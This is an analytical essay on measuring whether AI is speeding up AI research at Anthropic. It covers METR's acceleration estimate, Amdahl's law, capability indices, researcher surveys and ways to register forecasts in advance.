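Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller if Claude spends much of its time on tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. That is a real possibility, given that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

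The index will become more informative as it rises. Under Amdahl's law it should stop well short of 100%, and a long stall at 80%, for example, would be good evidence for that model. The expanding pie is harder to recognise. New human tasks would hold the share down, but Anthropic can count them only if it finds them in its records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents.

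### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic has another test that concerns speed directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic did not consider this threshold met. The documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

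On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a newer estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The estimate is based on Anthropic's scores on its own capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that this did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that figure, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

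It is a close call whether this amounts to a doubling because of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone brought it to 1.8. METR's full range for the pace was 1.3 to 3, so with the same 80% share, AI alone brought it to somewhere between 1.24 and 2.6. METR's Ajeya Cotra nonetheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi. On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy.

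METR also warned that its baseline might be too low, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index may also exaggerate real improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Even an exact doubling would be compatible with Amdahl's law. Thorstad's arithmetic for bottlenecks also works in reverse, so one divided by the measured speed-up gives a limit on how much of the work AI has left untouched:

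| Measured speed-up | Largest share of the work that AI could have left untouched |
|---|---|
| 1.35 | 74% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |

A doubling in the speed of AI research rules out the view that more than half of that research is beyond the reach of AI, but little else. The next few measurements will be more informative. In the explosion model, the speed-up should soon grow from 2x to 4x and then 8x, while under Amdahl's law it should approach a ceiling. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

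METR found that compute had not started to grow faster, but this doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, and a software explosion has to continue even then. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r fell by two-thirds without compute growth, so a company could double its pace of progress while its chip supply grew and still see progress fade if that supply stopped growing.

The acceleration still surprised many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and, as thezvi notes, METR's own team. A surprising result can have a modest Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that believers and sceptics gave it. If believers gave the result a 4% chance and sceptics 2%, the factor is 2, just as it would be with 60% and 30%. That would raise a 20% probability of an explosion to 33%. The reading is probably the best evidence for an explosion so far, but a sceptic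 can accept it and still think an explosion is unlikely.

### Time horizons and capability scores

Toner and colleagues thought METR's time horizon was unusually helpful for forecasting a few years ahead, because it had followed a fairly steady trend. METR calculates it by comparing an AI system's success rates on short and long tasks and finding the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This works well only if the test includes enough tasks that the system fails.

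The problem was already visible in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data. It reported only 14 samples, so one more success would change the success rate by seven percentage points. The estimate also depended heavily on the success rate required, falling to 27 minutes at 80%.

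Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that limit, an acceleration or a slowdown would be hard to see. METR could add longer tasks, but someone would have to design them and establish how long skilled people need for each. The tasks would also have to be messier to resemble real research.

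The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure with no such upper limit, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as AI systems master the old ones. It uses many models' scores on many tests to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The question is whether the index has started to rise faster. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that AI had reached a higher level of capability but that the rate of progress had not increased.

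A one-time jump in level is easy to confuse with a lasting change in rate over short periods. For example, if an index normally gains 15 points a year, a single jump of 8 points can at first look like a lasting doubling of the pace.

| Time since the change | Usual pace | Single jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 15.5 points | 15 points |
| 1 year | 15 points | 23 points | 30 points |
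| 2 years | 30 points | 38 points | 60 points |

Only the doubling resembles the start of an explosion, but after six months it is almost impossible to tell apart from the jump. The difference takes a year or two to become obvious.

Unreleased models also make the views harder to tell apart. thezvi disagrees with Naam's conclusion but accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. But Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October 2026 without releasing them. METR's figure of 1.9 includes unreleased models, while an earlier estimate of 1.7, from the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, excludes them. Naam's conclusion could therefore hold for the public models but not for progress inside the company.

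Outsiders cannot settle this by adding the new models to Epoch AI's chart. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

### Why company and university researchers differ

People inside the companies have seen more of this evidence than anyone else, and they are more inclined to expect an explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and nine at universities. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while the academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

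The participants offered competing explanations. A former company researcher said that people in the companies had watched one objection after another prove false. Others pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. One said that raising such scenarios at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

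If the company researchers already expected an explosion when they were hired, their confidence is little evidence of what they have seen since. A study could test this by asking new recruits for their probabilities when they start and again a year later. The existing study cannot show whether the researchers became confident before or after they were hired. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and describe their results as a snapshot of views, not a measure of consensus.

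Asked what evidence would change people's minds, eight participants mentioned coding ability, and five mentioned demonstrations, such as an AI system training a medium-sized language model almost entirely by itself. One company researcher proposed waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, which he or she thought was about five doublings away, or 20 months at an assumed doubling time of four months. Claude Mythos Preview is at most 1.3 doublings short of 40 hours, but METR would need longer tasks to determine when a model reaches that level.

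Most of these milestones would show that AI can do research, which is compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle. Some would fit the views of both camps. For example, a doctoral student who doubted that current language models could have groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, so that result would fit the student's view as well as the company researchers'.

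A more demanding test, suggested by a researcher at a large technology company, is whether AI systems get better at judging research ideas in fields they were not trained on. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Clear progress on that skill would therefore surprise many sceptics, though it would not show how fast research would go.

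### Who holds the data

*When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. The public therefore depends on organisations with an interest in the answer. Toner and colleagues argue that companies release so little because they have few incentives to collect the data, much of it is commercially sensitive, and they may choose what to publish to attract investment.

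Companies can have incentives both to overstate and to understate their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. But a company also has a reason to report less than a doubling if its own rules attach consequences to one. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for bias just by assuming that companies exaggerate.

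Employees' own estimates of their productivity are no substitute for measuring it. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

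An outside assessment with full access is better, but the public still has to take much of it on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other companies go faster. This is a serious reason to withhold the evidence, since publishing it could help to cause an intelligence explosion. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

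METR's assessment also covers only one company. OpenAI described its own progress in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Chan and colleagues cite its report that AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. That finding is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads. Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same index with outside validation. If several did, a shared trend would be more convincing than one company's figures.

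Governments could require such reports. Toner and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's frontier AI law do little to reveal how far companies have automated their research. They also warn that strict rules could backfire if companies let their lawyers decide what to share and stop talking to officials informally.

### Observations that would count for more

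The best observations are ones that the models predict differently. Five of them follow from the four models, with Amdahl's law and the expanding pie combined because people limit progress in both:

| Future observation | Explosion | Fizzle | People remain the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress when AI does most of the research and compute is fixed | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last | Each doubling takes longer | The pace rises, then depends on how fast people work |
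| Teams with ten times as much AI labour but the same compute | Many more improvements | More at first, then few | Few more, because people cannot review them all |
| The speed-up at Anthropic after the first doubling | Goes to 4 and beyond | Rises, then falls back | Settles near a ceiling, or rises while people take on new work |
| Human hours behind each improvement | Fall towards zero | Fall towards zero | Stop falling, or move to new kinds of work |
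| Tests of research ideas and strategy | AI reaches the top level and progress continues to speed up | AI reaches the top level but progress slows | AI stalls, or people find new tasks outside the tests |

No single row is enough to tell the views apart. Human hours can show whether people are still the bottleneck, but they cannot distinguish an explosion from a fizzle, because both involve full automation. The pace of progress with fixed compute can, and it is the most direct test of a software explosion.

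The result of that test would also become clearer over time. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of chips, the sixth doubling takes half as long as the first if r is 1.2 and twice as long if r is 0.8, a fourfold difference that even a rough measurement would show. But by then the software would already be between 32 and 64 times as efficient as it was at the start, so the clearest result would come after much of the change people wanted to be warned about.

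Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but one could reserve a fixed set of chips for a year, let AI systems do most of the research run on them, and record how long each gain in efficiency takes. The result might not hold for the largest models. A chip shortage or an agreed limit on computing power would provide a natural experiment on a larger scale, if companies had kept good records beforehand.

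### How to register predictions in advance

Because each camp can explain surprises afterwards, forecasters should publish their probabilities beforehand. One suitable question is how fast Anthropic's models will improve in 2027 compared with March 2024 to October 2025, measured on the same index that METR used. Two forecasters might answer like this:

| Pace in 2027 compared with the old pace | Believer | Sceptic | Bayes factor for the believer's view | A probability of 20% becomes |
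|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 times | 10% | 35% | 0.29 | 7% |
| 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 55% | 0.55 | 12% |
| Above 3 times | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

Once they publish these numbers, neither can claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened. In the middle row, a pace of 2.5 times counts slightly against an explosion here because the believer had predicted more, even though such a pace would feel like strong support for one.

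Forecasters should give separate numbers in case compute grows more slowly or companies pause training. They should also set a time limit on excuses about pauses or technical obstacles. For example, someone who blames poor software for a model's trouble with a mouse and keyboard should say by what date better software should have fixed it. A third party can keep a dated copy of the forecast so that nobody can revise it unnoticed.

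Confidential data need not prevent this. The forecasters could agree on the exact calculation and give it to an evaluator with access to the company's records, who would publish only which row of the table the result falls in. That would reveal the pace but not its causes, which Anthropic says it wants to protect. Both sides would have to agree on the evaluator before seeing any results, because neither could check the calculation afterwards.
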